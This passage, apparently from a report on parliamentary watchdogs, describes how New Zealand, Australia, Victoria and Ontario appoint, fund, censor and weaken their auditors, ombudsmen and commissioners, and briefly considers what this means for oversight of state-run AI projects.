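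The committee took over appointments from ministers after some were handled clumsily. The Department of Justice had twice advertised for an Ombudsman without consulting the Speaker or the Chief Ombudsman, and once it had even decided where the new Ombudsman would work. Small parties complained that ministers consulted them too late, and in one case an MP proposed a rival candidate on the floor of the House.

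An appointment now goes through these steps:

1. The officer tells the Speaker that the post will become vacant, and the Speaker consults the parties and the relevant minister.
2. A recruitment firm advertises the job and helps to draw up a shortlist.
3. A subcommittee of five or six interviews the candidates. It normally includes the Speaker, the minister or a substitute, and MPs from the governing party, the main opposition party and smaller parties.
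4. The subcommittee agrees on one name and recommends it to the full committee, which also tries to agree unanimously.
5. The government puts a motion to the House, which can debate the choice before it votes.
6. The Governor-General makes the appointment.

The finance minister, whose spending the Auditor-General will examine, can still help to choose the Auditor-General. But the minister is only one member of a subcommittee that is supposed to agree on a candidate, and cannot simply pick someone and inform the opposition.

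As an exception to the unanimity rule, the Speaker can let a nomination go ahead without full agreement if there is no prospect of reaching it, further talks would be unreasonable and the public interest requires an appointment. The parties still opposed must also represent only "a small minority of Parliament". This stops one small party from blocking an appointment, but it leaves the main opposition party with something close to a veto.

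Beattie described two appointments that almost went wrong. In one, the government and opposition members of a subcommittee, equal in number, disagreed about who should be an Ombudsman. A tied vote would have failed, so the Speaker adjourned the meeting for two days, after which the members agreed on a candidate. In the other, an opposition member strongly opposed the majority's choice for deputy auditor-general, but eventually let the name go forward without a vote and then took no further part.

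The House itself does not have to be unanimous. In 2017 it approved Upton, a former environment minister from the National Party, which was then in government. RMLA's *Parliament votes in Simon Upton as next Environment Commissioner* (2017) reported that every party except New Zealand First supported him. Carbon News' *Upton gets job, but not everyone is pleased* (2017) reported New Zealand First's objection that a former National minister could not be seen as impartial. That worry was reasonable, but Labour, National's main rival, had voted for him. Labour was in government when Upton was reappointed for five years from October 2022, a term recorded in the New Zealand Gazette's *Reappointment of Parliamentary Commissioner for the Environment* (2022).

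Both larger offices changed hands in 2025. John Allen began a five-year term as Chief Ombudsman on 31 March, according to the New Zealand Gazette's *Appointment of Ombudsman* (2025). RNZ's *Allen likely to take-over from Boshier as Chief Ombudsman* (2025) reported that the committee had backed him unanimously. Allen had previously run the foreign ministry and the postal service, so he knew the kind of organisation he would be investigating and may have known some of the people. Grant Taylor began a seven-year term as Auditor-General on 3 July, according to the Gazette's *Appointment of Controller and Auditor-General* (2025). None of the three posts was due to fall vacant in 2026.

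Parliament took a long time to find Allen. His predecessor, Peter Boshier, had to resign when he turned 72 in March 2024. The date was predictable, but Parliament had no successor ready, and Boshier stayed on for another year at its request. All-party agreement may not produce an officer any faster than a prime minister would, but people with complaints still had an Ombudsman to go to during the delay.

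The requirement to seek unanimity comes from a 2002 committee report. The statutes require only that the House recommend a candidate, which it can do by majority vote, so a government with a majority could abandon the convention without changing any Act. One party could seldom do this alone, because New Zealand has used proportional representation since 1996 and most governments since then have needed the support of more than one party. Beattie thought that this electoral change had done a good deal to reduce ministers' influence over the committee. A similar committee might offer less protection in a country whose electoral system usually gives one party a majority.

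### Budgets outside the government's budget

In 1989 the officers of Parliament asked for permanent funding that would not need a vote each year. The Finance and Expenditure Committee refused, and proposed that MPs approve the money through a special committee. The finance minister now invites the officers each year to submit their requests to the Officers of Parliament Committee. The committee questions them in private and takes advice from the Treasury, including on the cabinet's criteria for budget requests. It then recommends a figure for each office. The House votes on those figures separately from the government's budget and asks the Governor-General to include them in the main spending bill.

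Trevor Mallard, then the Speaker, explained in RNZ's *Feeding the hand that bites you* (2019) that the point of this is to have a cross-party committee, rather than the finance minister, decide how much money the officers get. In that year's friendly debate, two of the three MPs who spoke were ministers, and both welcomed more money for the officers who would investigate them.

In 2023 the committee agreed to give the Auditor-General an extra $16 million over three years, because the pandemic had made audits more complicated and costs were rising faster than fees. Jan Logie, a Green MP, warned that a government could otherwise run down the officers' funding to avoid scrutiny, according to RNZ's *Officers of Parliament face more complex and demanding environment* (2023). She also did not want their budgets to compete directly with the pay of nurses and teachers. She was probably right that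 the officers would lose that competition, because most people, as she admitted, do not know what an Ombudsman does.

For the year to June 2027, the New Zealand Government's *Vote Audit* (2026) gives the Auditor-General $193.4 million, up from $184.6 million. About $153 million of this comes from audit fees and similar charges. General taxation provides only $23.5 million for performance audits, inquiries, advice to Parliament and the Controller function. In Britain, by contrast, Parliament directly funds most of the National Audit Office's work.

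The Ombudsman's budget rises from $55.1 million to $61.4 million, but $6.8 million of the new total is for new technology, which the office is paying for from its own reserves. Without this, the budget would have fallen slightly, although the office had dealt with more complaints than planned the year before.

Funding through an all-party committee does not guarantee timely audits. The Auditor-General's office expected to issue 68 per cent of audit reports on time in 2025/26, against a target of 80 per cent. It also expected 750 organisations to have overdue audit reports at the end of that year, rather than the 495 it had planned for.

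Following up on problems like these is mostly the job of other committees, which have not always done it. In 2005 the Officers of Parliament Committee found that the Finance and Expenditure Committee had not examined the Auditor-General's performance in any depth for two years, and wrote to ask it to do so. The officers' own reports have automatically gone to a committee only since 2008, and that committee can still decide not to ask for a briefing.

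### The Controller function

The Auditor-General is also the Controller, who checks that the government spends money only as Parliament has authorised. Parliament gives this authority through appropriations, which limit how much the government may spend, for what purpose, and when. For example, the Ombudsman's main appropriation for 2026/27 allows up to $60.2 million for investigating complaints and related work. If the Ombudsman spent $1 million of that on a new building, the spending would be unlawful even if the total stayed within $60.2 million.

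The *Public Finance Act 1989* sets out how the Controller enforces these limits:

1. The Treasury sends the Controller a report each month, which the Controller's staff use to compare spending with the appropriations.
2. If something looks wrong, the staff ask the Treasury or the department to explain it.
3. If the Controller has reason to believe that spending was unlawful or went beyond an appropriation, the Controller can direct the responsible minister to report to the House.
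4. If the Controller has reason to believe that further payments would be unlawful, the Controller can direct that they stop.

Suppose Parliament appropriates $40 million for grants to flooded farms in the year to 30 June. The department pays out $37 million by the end of April and another $4 million in May, for a total of $41 million. Late in the financial year, the finance minister can approve a small overspend, which for an appropriation of this size means up to 2 per cent, or $800,000. Even if the minister had approved the full $800,000 in advance, $200,000 of the May payments would have had no authority.

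The Controller would see the problem in the report for May. By then the farmers would have the money, and the Controller could not recover it. But if the department planned to pay out another $4 million in June, the Controller could stop those payments until Parliament or the government provided lawful authority for them. The government would also have to ask Parliament to validate the $200,000, which means approving it after it was spent.

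This check covers more than the British one, which applies only to the release of money from the central fund. New Zealand's Controller usually reviews spending after it happens and can see whether the department used the money for the right purpose, but cannot stop a payment merely because it is wasteful.

Controllers have very rarely, if ever, needed to stop payments. Departments have good reason to seek proper authority once the Controller starts asking questions, because a public finding of unlawful spending embarrasses them and their minister. A similar power over a state-run AI project would depend on how narrowly Parliament had described what the money was for.

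A government with a majority can make spending lawful after the Controller has ruled against it. In 2006 Kevin Brady, then Auditor-General, found that parties had unlawfully spent about $1.17 million of parliamentary funding on advertising before the 2005 election. Labour, which led the government, was responsible for the largest share. Parliament then passed an Act that retrospectively made the spending lawful. Labour still repaid its share, so Brady's report had some effect.

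### The resignation of Martin Matthews

The committee's most difficult case was Martin Matthews, an Auditor-General it had itself recommended, who took office in February 2017. He had previously been chief executive of the Ministry of Transport, where a senior manager, Joanne Harrison, had stolen more than $700,000 using false invoices. Staff had raised concerns about Harrison, and critics alleged that Matthews had been too slow to act on warnings about her. Nobody accused him of taking any money. The episode was still awkward for an Auditor-General, whose office examines how other public bodies deal with fraud.

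Matthews stood aside in May while the committee had Sir Maarten Wevers, a former senior public servant, review whether Matthews was suitable for the post. Matthews resigned in early August, before the House had voted on his future. The committee did not publish Wevers's review.

Matthews later objected that the process had been unfair and had in effect forced him out. He and 14 others petitioned Parliament to review how the committee had treated him. The list of reports in charitydata.co.nz's *Officers of Parliament* shows that the same committee reported on the petition in June 2020. It was therefore judging a complaint about its own conduct, although an election had changed its membership by then.

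By law the House could have removed Matthews only on grounds such as misconduct or neglect of duty, and MPs would have had to make the case in public. His resignation made that unnecessary, as Sir John Bourn's had in Britain. Matthews's case is harder to assess, though, because the review was kept secret and the public could not judge whether he had failed badly enough to lose his job.

The New Zealand system protects officers well from ministers, but less well from the parties acting together. Confidential discussion helps parties compromise over a candidate, but it can disadvantage an officer who is in trouble. The committee's agreement also worked against Matthews. When a government attacks a watchdog, the opposition has a reason to defend it, but an officer who loses the confidence of an all-party committee may have nobody left in Parliament to defend them.

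The office did not have to stop publishing after Matthews left, though the search for his successor took nearly a year. In Scoop's *Statement from the Deputy Controller and Auditor-General*, the deputy, Greg Schollum, said the office would carry on while Parliament found a replacement. Schollum led it until 2018, according to PASAI. The House agreed on John Ryan in April that year, and his seven-year term began on 2 July, as Scoop's *New Controller and Auditor-General* reported.

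### Why Scotland studied the model

The Scottish Parliament's problem was the number of new watchdogs being proposed, rather than a government that wanted fewer. Ferguson counted seven parliamentary officials in Scotland in 2010, and by 2024 MPs and campaigners were proposing several more, including commissioners for disabled people, older people, future generations, and victims of crime. Each proposal was difficult to refuse because its cause was sympathetic, but each new commissioner would need staff, an office and a committee with time to read the reports.

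In 2024 the Scottish Parliament's finance committee investigated the growing number of such offices in Scotland. It took an interest in New Zealand, which has about the same population but only three, and which had written criteria for refusing new ones. Scotland also had some criteria, but they had not stopped the increase.

The finance committee called for a pause in creating new commissioners and a full review, and the Scottish Parliament set up a separate committee to conduct it. In June 2025 that committee recommended against any new commissioner whose main job would be to speak up for a particular group or cause, which the finance committee had already argued was work for elected members. On that reasoning, a Scottish AI commissioner who mainly campaigned for safer AI would be hard to justify, but one with the power to inspect the government's own systems might have a better case.

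## Australia: an audit report censored by the Attorney-General

In 2018 Grant Hehir, then Australia's Auditor-General, completed an audit of the army's new armoured vehicles. He could not tell Parliament whether he had found them good value, because the Attorney-General, Christian Porter, a member of the government buying them, had ordered him to leave out part of the report. Porter used section 37 of the *Auditor-General Act 1997*, an Act that protects the auditor well in most other respects.

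### An officer with no implied powers

The Act followed many of the recommendations in *Guarding the Independence of the Auditor-General*, a 1996 report by the parliamentary audit committee, now the Joint Committee of Public Accounts and Audit. It calls the Auditor-General "an independent officer of the Parliament", but section 8 also provides that this title gives no implied powers to the auditor or to Parliament. Each has only the powers set out in legislation. This stops a parliamentary majority from giving auditors orders on the theory that they are its servants. It also means an auditor cannot use the title to claim a general right to tell Parliament whatever the office finds.

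The responsible minister chooses a candidate for Auditor-General, whom the Governor-General can appoint only if the committee approves. The term is ten years and cannot be renewed. The committee's chair normally comes from the governing party, so the opposition has a weaker say than in Britain, where the prime minister needs an opposition MP's agreement. A minister can appoint an acting Auditor-General without asking the committee, although the Act requires a permanent appointment "as soon as practicable".

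To remove an Auditor-General, both houses of Parliament must ask the Governor-General to do so in the same session, for misbehaviour or incapacity. Australian governments seldom have a majority in the Senate, the elected upper house, so they would usually need votes from other parties. The auditor must take account of Parliament's priorities, but nobody can order the auditor to start an audit, drop one or conduct one in a particular way.

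### A budget that ministers decide

The auditor's funding is less protected. The committee can ask for the audit office's draft estimates before each federal budget, and the auditor must supply them early enough for the committee to make recommendations. Ministers do not have to follow those recommendations when they decide what to propose to Parliament, which then votes on it. In Britain, by contrast, the Public Accounts Commission puts its own figure to the House of Commons.

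If an appropriation Act lets the finance minister reduce the funds Parliament has voted for departments, under section 50 the minister cannot use that power against the audit office. The minister can still direct when the office gets its money and in what instalments. An independent tribunal normally sets the Auditor-General's salary, which comes from the government's central fund without an annual vote.

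The committee used its right to comment on 2 April 2019, when it tabled a statement on the audit office's draft estimates, according to Parliament of Australia's *Lapsed Inquiries*. In March 2022 the Joint Committee of Public Accounts and Audit's *Report 491 Review of the Auditor-General Act 1997* (2022) discussed the office's resources again, and also whether to make it a parliamentary department, like those that serve the two houses. Under the version of the Act in force in October 2023, the office's staff were still employed under public service law and ministers still decided the size of its budget request.

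### What the auditor can see

The Australian Act gives its auditor stronger rights to information than the British and Canadian Acts. Under section 32, the auditor can order any person, inside or outside government, to hand over documents, answer questions or give evidence on oath. Anyone who refuses commits an offence. Section 33 lets auditors enter the premises of companies that receive federal money for a particular purpose, and copy documents there. Section 18B lets them audit such a company's work for the government directly, even if the company is private.

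Section 30 also provides explicitly that legal professional privilege, which defeated Ontario's auditor in the Laurentian case, does not limit these powers. Showing a document to the auditor does not otherwise affect the privilege. An Australian auditor could therefore read a department's legal advice about a faulty AI system. The audit office has already examined how the tax office governs its AI.

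A state-run AI project could still avoid some of this scrutiny. If ministers set it up as a government business enterprise, a state body that operates commercially, the auditor could begin a performance audit only if the committee requested one. Section 56 also allows regulations to modify how the Act applies to an intelligence or security agency. Ministers could therefore narrow the auditor's powers over an AI project inside such an agency without a new Act, although either house can normally disallow a regulation.

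### What section 37 keeps from Parliament

The auditor's wide access comes with a restriction on what the auditor may publish. Under section 37 the Auditor-General must leave information out of a public report if the Auditor-General thinks that disclosing it would be contrary to the public interest. The Auditor-General must also leave it out if the Attorney-General thinks so and issues a certificate to that effect. Either of them must rely on at least one of six grounds:

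- Disclosure would prejudice Australia's security, defence or international relations.
- It would reveal the deliberations or decisions of the cabinet or a cabinet committee.
- It would prejudice relations between the federal government and a state.
- It would reveal something that the federal government and a state had told each other in confidence.
- It would unfairly prejudice the commercial interests of any person or body.
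- The government could object to disclosure in court for some other reason.

The auditor may not give the information to either house, a committee or any member, even in private. When the Attorney-General has issued a certificate, the published report must state that information has been left out and on which ground. The auditor may also write a confidential version for the prime minister, the finance minister and the ministers responsible for the matter. Ministers in charge of a bad purchase can therefore read findings about it that are withheld from the MPs who are supposed to question them.

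An Attorney-General could cite commercial interests to keep Parliament from learning that an AI model the government bought had failed its safety tests.

The audit committee had considered the dangers of this power in 2001, before anyone had used it. Parliament of Australia's *Review of the Auditor-General Act 1997* accepted that the Attorney-General might have a conflict of interest, as a member of the executive that the auditor examines. It also noted that in the state of Victoria the auditor alone decided what to publish. The committee kept the federal power because defence and national security might sometimes require a government decision.

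Pat Barrett, then Auditor-General, agreed, arguing that a government knows more about security risks than an auditor does. He thought "it would be a very brave Attorney-General" who resisted a persuasive case for publication. The committee also expected an Attorney-General to be restrained by court review, questions in Parliament and the risk of a public row with the auditor.

Barrett's argument is a good one for military secrets but much weaker for the commercial ground, because an auditor who has spent months studying a contract may well know better than the Attorney-General what would be unfair to the contractor.

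### Buying the Hawkei

The Hawkei is a light armoured vehicle that Thales Australia, part of a French defence company, designed for the Australian army. The Australian National Audit Office chose to audit its purchase because the purchase was large and slow, and because the Department of Defence had invited only one company to tender. The United States was also starting to build a similar vehicle in much greater numbers.

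Defence had started looking for a vehicle in 2006. In 2008 it joined the American Joint Light Tactical Vehicle programme, at a cost of A$43 million. After heavy lobbying from industry, it also began to invest in Australian designs, which it had previously judged risky and expensive. In December 2011 it made the Hawkei its main Australian option, although it was the least developed of the Australian designs. That month Defence also stopped paying into the American programme, which seemed likely to face long delays or cancellation. Within days, the United States decided to continue the programme.

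Defence lost its best source of information about a comparable vehicle when it left. In August 2015 it told the government that the Hawkei would cost about 23 per cent more than the American vehicle but would be more capable. Its figures for the American vehicle were from 2011 and came from public sources. A week after this advice, the United States chose a manufacturer, and newer cost information became available. Defence did not explain the full implications to its minister or use the information to bargain. Its own records indicate that Thales refused to negotiate anything significant once it knew the government had approved the purchase.

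Accounts of the deal give different prices because they count different things. The Australian National Audit Office's *Army's Protected Mobility Vehicle—Light* (2018), the confidential version of the audit, contains the breakdown:

| Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|
| A$1,328.5 million | Defence's contract with Thales |
| A$1.9 billion | all approved funding for the project, including the contract |
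| A$293.9 million | related costs outside the project's funding |
| A$2.2 billion | project funding and related costs together |

The contract was for 1,100 vehicles and 1,058 trailers. Most of the related costs presumably came from the A$221.3 million that Defence spent on more Bushmasters, an older Thales vehicle, to keep the company's factory at Bendigo open until it could start making Hawkeis. Defence left this money out when it assessed whether the Hawkei was good value.

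### Thales goes to court

The auditor can show extracts from a draft report to people with a special interest in it. Thales received its extracts on 6 November 2017 and had 28 days to comment. It objected to a passage comparing the cost of the two vehicles. On 19 December it learned that Hehir did not think publishing the passage would be contrary to the public interest. In January the audit office told Thales it planned to table the report in the week of 5 February 2018. On 29 January Thales asked the Federal Court to stop the auditor from publishing the passage.

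Thales Australia's *Originating application for judicial review* (2018) concerned six paragraphs of the draft. According to Thales, they implied that the American vehicle was comparable to the Hawkei but cost about half as much, which would make the Hawkei harder to export. The company argued that this would be unfair because the vehicles had different specifications and the auditors had taken the American prices from press releases and news reports. It also complained that the comparison ignored benefits that Australia would get only by buying the Hawkei. It asked the court to quash Hehir's decision and declare that publication would be against the public interest.

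The complaint about evidence was reasonable, since a price in a press release may not include everything a buyer pays for. But the Act already requires the auditor to consider any written comments that arrive within the 28 days and to include all of them in the final report. Readers could have seen Thales's objections there and decided how much weight to give the comparison.

Thales used judicial review law to try to make the Auditor-General suppress more information, although the committee had expected in 2001 that the law would restrain an Attorney-General who suppressed too much.

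### An audit without a conclusion

Porter signed his certificate, the first under the 1997 Act, on 28 June 2018, five months after Thales went to court. He cited "one or both" of two grounds: harm to security, defence or international relations, and unfair harm to commercial interests. The omissions in the report's summary are all marked with both grounds, so a reader cannot tell whether publishing a given passage might endanger soldiers or would only embarrass Thales.

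The certificate covered part of Hehir's overall conclusion, and auditing standards required him to state a clear conclusion on the question he had set out to answer. He did not think he could meet that requirement by publishing only the rest. Under the standards, he could either abandon or narrow the audit, or publish a "disclaimer of conclusion", a formal statement that the auditor cannot give an opinion. Auditors normally issue a disclaimer when they have too little evidence. Hehir explained that he had enough evidence and had reached a conclusion, but that the certificate prevented him from reporting it.

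He chose the disclaimer and published the report in September, about seven months later than he had planned. A grey box replaced a passage in the middle of his conclusion. Before the box, he credited Defence with extensive testing and a design that met most of the army's requirements. After it, he warned that Defence had taken on extra risk by starting limited production before Thales had fixed the vehicle's reliability problems.

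Parliament received the public version, which kept Defence's estimate that the Hawkei would cost 23 per cent more than the American vehicle. The auditors had criticised that estimate as out of date. Their own newer comparison, which Parliament apparently did not receive, implied that the Hawkei cost about twice as much, if Thales described the draft correctly.

On 6 September Hehir sent the full report to the prime minister and the ministers for finance, defence and defence industry. Defence had continued with the purchase while Porter considered the certificate, and had spent A$463.1 million on the project by the end of June. Even a complete report in September would have come too late to influence that spending.

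### Was the censorship justified?

Thales welcomed the omissions, claiming in its response to the audit that the withheld information could have "endangered soldiers' lives" or unfairly harmed commercial interests. The audit office replied that it often handled sensitive military information and had worked through the risks with Defence during the audit.

The committee's inquiry supported the audit office on this point, finding that the report would not have published any national security information against Defence's wishes, according to The Canberra Times. It did so even though the committee's chair came from the governing coalition. In the Joint Committee of Public Accounts and Audit's *2018-19 Annual Report*, the chair attributed the committee's bipartisan approach partly to its freedom to choose its own work.

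The remaining argument was commercial. The government was concerned about Thales's business and about "sovereign industrial capability", meaning Australia's ability to design and make its own military equipment. A lost export sale could have cost taxpayers money too, because the government owned intellectual property in the Hawkei and might have earned royalties.

But the American prices were already public, and a foreign army considering the Hawkei would surely have made its own comparison. The same argument could also justify censoring almost any critical audit of an Australian arms manufacturer, because the criticism could make the company's products harder to sell.

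Hehir called the certificate the most significant issue of his time in the job, and warned in his annual report that the possibility of another was a continuing risk to his independence. The dispute also cost his office A$223,000 in legal fees, which contributed to an operating loss that year. A large defence company can afford such fees more easily than an audit office.

### What the committee could do about it

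Hehir wrote to the Joint Committee of Public Accounts and Audit about the certificate on 5 July 2018, six days after he received it. The committee held public hearings on 19 October and 21 November, and its *Additional Documents* include a letter that Porter sent the day before the second hearing. The committee tabled its report, *Issuing of a Certificate under section 37 of the Auditor-General Act 1997*, on 2 April 2019, a few weeks before a general election.

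It called for a similar inquiry whenever an Attorney-General issues another certificate. This would at least ensure some publicity, and a minister might hesitate knowing an inquiry would follow. But section 37 bars the auditor from showing the committee what the certificate covers, so its members would have to decide, without help from the person who knew most about the missing material, whether the censorship was justified.

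### How the price comparison came out

The public learned the gist of the disputed passage from Thales's own court application. Thales had asked the court to prohibit publication of the subject matter of the six paragraphs, but it had to describe the comparison to explain why it would hurt the company's exports. The Senate's Finance and Public Administration committee received the application as a tabled document, and a copy is now on Parliament's website.

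The prime minister's department also released a copy of the confidential report under freedom of information law. It withheld the whole page on which the conclusion began, citing exemptions for defence, internal deliberations, the government's financial interests and business information. The released copy contains a lot of detail about how Defence bought the Hawkei, but not the judgement that Porter suppressed.

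### The law since 2018

Hehir asked for a review of the Act during the parliament elected in 2019, and the committee carried one out. The review's terms of reference included the operation of section 37, and the committee reported in March 2022. In October 2023, the Act still contained the Attorney-General's power and all six grounds, including the commercial one.

An earlier amendment had made the power clearer. The original text covered cases where the Auditor-General "decides" to omit information because of a certificate. In 2001 the Joint Committee of Public Accounts and Audit worried that "decides" suggested the auditor had a choice, and recommended changing it. According to the committee, the government accepted four of its five recommendations that year. The word no longer appears in that provision.

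The government later tried to extend official secrecy to the national cabinet, in which the prime minister meets the leaders of the states and territories. *Govt's national cabinet secrecy bid an attempt to redeem its failure*, an opinion article in the Canberra Times, criticised the bill. It would have made the national cabinet a committee of the federal cabinet in law, after Justice White had rejected the government's argument that it already was one. The bill would also have amended 17 Acts to stop the Auditor-General, the Ombudsman and others from disclosing the national cabinet's documents. The October 2023 text of the Auditor-General Act contains no such change.

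## Victoria and Ontario: governments that weakened their watchdogs by statute

In 1997 the government of Victoria, an Australian state, took away its Auditor-General's power to carry out audits but left him in office. In 2018 the government of Ontario closed three watchdogs' offices with a single Act. Neither government had to prove misconduct or hold a vote on dismissing anyone, because the rules on removal protect only the person in a post. Where a parliament can change any law by simple majority, a government with a majority can break up an office, narrow its role or repeal the Act that created it.

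Delegates to INTOSAI's 2004 conference generally agreed that most legislatures were too weak against their own governments to protect their auditors' independence, according to *Independent Officers of Parliament* (Cullen, 2011).

### The case for putting audits out to tender

Jeff Kennett became premier of Victoria in 1992, leading a Liberal and National coalition that later privatised many state services. Ches Baragwanath had been Auditor-General since 1988. A 1994 Act explicitly allowed him to audit the efficiency and effectiveness of public bodies, and he did so more and more often. An opinion article in Crikey claims that this irritated Kennett and his treasurer, who did not want an auditor judging whether their programmes benefited the community.

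The government's official reason was competition. Under the federal National Competition Policy, Australian states had to look for laws that restricted competition without good reason. Victoria's Audit Act restricted competition because it allowed only the Auditor-General to audit the government. Victoria began a review of the Act in November 1996. *The Accountability and Independence of the Auditors-General of Australia* (De Martinis and Clark, 2003) reports that no other state or territory had reviewed its auditor's Act under this policy.

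According to *The Victorian Audit Act Review* (Wood, 1997), the review team recommended putting every audit out to tender. It expected competition to bring in a wider range of skills and improve the quality of audits. It accepted that the existing system had served Victoria well and that audits might cost more if tendered, but judged that the benefits would outweigh any extra cost. It also wanted to replace performance audits with less rigorous "performance reviews", because it considered the audits subjective.

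Baragwanath criticized the plan as "an ideological experiment" in the Auditor-General of Victoria's *Report on Ministerial Portfolios* (1997), which he presented to Parliament that May. Under the plan, most of his staff would move to Audit Victoria, a new state body whose board the government would appoint, so the government would control the people who audited it. He would become a "contractor-general" who could not conduct an audit himself.

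The review team had claimed in its report that the plan would make Baragwanath more independent. He would become an officer of Parliament, a parliamentary committee would have to agree to each appointment, and his office's money would come through Parliament's budget. Baragwanath pointed out that the government had rejected the last two changes when a parliamentary committee proposed them earlier.

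The auditor's office had used private firms since the early 1980s, and engaged 76 contractors in 1997-98. Competition was therefore a reasonable argument for hiring more of them, but not for taking away the auditor's own staff or ending performance audits.

### Protests and a by-election

Kennett accepted the review's findings on 24 April 1997, a day after Baragwanath published a damaging report on possible corruption in the ambulance system. Burville (1997), in *Pulling the watchdog's teeth*, reported that opponents thought the government was trying to silence criticism. The ambulance report cannot have prompted the review, which had started five months earlier, but the timing reflected badly on the government.

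More than 1,000 people attended a protest meeting on 14 May. *Victorian auditor-general under threat* (Beechey, 1997) reports that other meetings followed around the state, including one in August in the Melbourne suburb of Wantirna, where residents could put their objections to the local Liberal MP. Some coalition MPs also objected. The Age reported that Kennett was willing to let the auditor keep a few staff, while more than 100 still moved to Audit Victoria.

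Roger Pescott, a former Liberal minister, resigned from Parliament in protest. Nebauer (1997) reported in *Mitcham by-election* that most MPs had not seen the draft legislation before it reached the party room. A poll put Labor on 60 per cent in Pescott's marginal seat after minor candidates' votes were redistributed. Labor won the seat on 13 December, but Parliament passed the Act that month.

The Act was milder than the review had proposed. According to the Victorian Auditor-General's Office's *Annual Report 1997–98*, performance audits continued and Baragwanath alone remained responsible for reporting to Parliament. He also became an independent officer of Parliament, with funding through Parliament's budget. But from July 1998 he had to start contracting out all the audit work, to private firms or to Audit Victoria. His staff did not know for certain who would be moving until 30 June,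 the day before the change.

The protests had therefore saved the auditor's reports but not the team that collected the evidence for them. Des Pearson, a later Auditor-General, thought repeated tendering undermined independence, because a bidder would hesitate to criticise a government that might re-engage it (Pearson (2012), in *Trends in public sector audit legislation*). Although the Auditor-General appointed the contractors, an accounting firm might also want work from the departments it was auditing, and Audit Victoria's directors owed their jobs to the government.

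### How a hung parliament restored the office

In September 1999 the coalition lost its majority, but Labor did not win one. Three independent MPs held the balance of power and offered to support whichever side would legislate for their charter of good governance, as Inside Story recounts. The first demand in the charter was to repeal the 1997 Act.

Steve Bracks, the Labor leader, accepted the whole charter. In *Steve Bracks Responds To The Independents’ Charter* (1999), he promised to let the Auditor-General conduct audits again, give the office another A$2 million a year and protect its independence in the state constitution. He said this would be the first legislation his government passed.

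Kennett gave way too. At a press conference on 13 October, reporters asked whether his offer would still stand if he went into opposition. He replied that most of it depended on his forming a government, but that he would honour the commitment on the Auditor-General "regardless of what happens" (*Jeff Kennett Press Conference In Response To Independents’ Charter* (1999)). This mattered because the independents chose Labor, which took office with a minority in both houses.

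The new government restored the auditor's powers and dissolved Audit Victoria. The Victorian Auditor-General's Office did not complete its "corporate rebuild" until 2000–01, according to its *Annual Report 2000–01*.

In *Independent Parliamentarians and Accountable Government*, Costar (2008) compared six agreements between independent MPs and Australian state governments and judged Victoria's the most effective. He also noted that rural and regional voters had turned the Kennett government out. These voters had many other complaints, including about local services, so the auditor was not the only issue. If the coalition had won a few more seats, the 1997 Act would probably have stayed in force.

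### The referendum requirement of 2003

Labor won majorities in both houses in 2002 and used them to entrench its changes, making them harder to undo than ordinary legislation. The *Constitution (Parliamentary Reform) Act 2003* entrenched the part of the state constitution that deals with the Auditor-General, along with new sections on the Ombudsman and the Electoral Commissioner.

The constitution gives the Auditor-General "complete discretion" over the job and protects the office from anyone's direction. To change these provisions, a government must now:

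1. pass a bill through both houses;
2. wait at least 59 days;
3. win a majority of the votes cast in a referendum.

A bill passed without the required referendum is void. Repealing the referendum rule also requires a referendum, so a government can't remove it by an ordinary vote and then change the other provisions it protects.

This would make it much harder to repeat what Kennett did, though not necessarily impossible. The Audit Act sets out the details of the auditor's work, and Parliament can amend it in the usual way. If a future government amended it to require every audit to be contracted out, the auditor could argue that this conflicted with "complete discretion", and a court might have to decide.

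The referendum requirement also does not protect the office's funding. Pearson complained that ministers still determined his office's budget and that public service rules still covered its staff. Increasingly, he also could not audit private companies that delivered public services. The four people who had held the post since 1988, including Baragwanath, later warned that the outdated Audit Act threatened the office's ability to investigate government programmes (Doyle, Pearson and colleagues, in *Victoria's outdated Audit Act needs urgent attention*). The state's Ombudsman, whose independence the constitution also protects, has repeatedly complained of underfunding, according to Open Forum's *Restoring Parliament*.

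The requirement may also not be legally binding. An Australian state parliament can bind its successors only within limits set by a higher law, the Australia Act 1986. Taylor (2016), in *Victoria’s Parliament and Constitution*, explains that the protected law must concern the constitution, powers or procedure of Parliament. He thinks many of the 2003 provisions fail this test, such as a clause requiring a three-fifths majority to privatise water services. Roszkowski (2010), in *Effective Entrenchment of Human Rights in Victoria*, also doubts that provisions outside these subjects are binding.

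A court could reasonably decide either way on the Auditor-General, whose office works for Parliament and reports to it but is not part of it. A government that wanted to ignore the requirement would still have to argue in public that part of the state's constitution was invalid, and might lose in court.

Taylor also criticises Labor for imposing the referendum rule without holding a referendum on it. The rule let a temporary majority make its preferences very hard for later majorities to change. Such a rule is easier to justify for an auditor, whom any opposition will need, than for a policy on water companies.

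### Ontario closes three offices

Doug Ford's Progressive Conservatives won a majority in Ontario in June 2018 and said they had inherited a deficit of about C$15 billion. In their autumn economic statement on 15 November, they proposed cutting the number of officers of the legislature from nine to six. The Restoring Trust, Transparency and Accountability Act became law three weeks later, and the three offices closed the following spring.

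| Office closed | Where its main work went | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Environmental Commissioner | Auditor General | The environment ministry took over teaching people about their environmental rights |
| French Language Services Commissioner | Ombudsman | A commissioner on the Ombudsman's staff replaced the separate officer |
| Provincial Advocate for Children and Youth | Ombudsman | The Ombudsman took over investigations, but not the job of speaking up for children |

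The government argued that merging the offices would save money and avoid duplication, and that larger watchdogs would continue the work. Small offices each need their own managers, lawyers and premises. The Public Policy Forum had also recommended fewer, larger offices earlier that year.

Critics replied that the savings would be trivial in a provincial budget of more than C$150 billion, and that the Auditor General and Ombudsman would need some of the money for their new duties. They also suspected political motives. Dianne Saxe, the Environmental Commissioner, had criticised the government in September for scrapping the province's carbon market. There is no proof that the government closed her office for this reason, and it closed two others at the same time. But closing the offices let it remove all three commissioners without having to show that any of them had done anything wrong.

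The loss of the child advocate was the most serious. Irwin Elman, who held the post, learned of the plan from the media. His office had helped children in state care make their own case to officials, which is different from investigating complaints. Lisa MacLeod, the minister for children's services, promised to be a fierce advocate for the children herself, but she was also responsible for the system that many of them were complaining about.

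The government made a partial concession to French speakers after thousands protested around the province. It agreed that the Ombudsman's office would have its own French-language commissioner, but the commissioner would work for the Ombudsman and would not be an officer of the legislature.

The Auditor General continued to criticise the government's environmental policies independently after the transfer. In December 2019 Bonnie Lysyk, the auditor in the Laurentian case, reported that the government's climate plan would achieve between about a third and three-quarters of the emissions cuts it promised. In August 2023 she found that the government had favoured certain developers when it opened protected land around Toronto to housing. The housing minister resigned and Ford reversed the decision. A small environmental office might have found it harder to investigate land deals on that scale.

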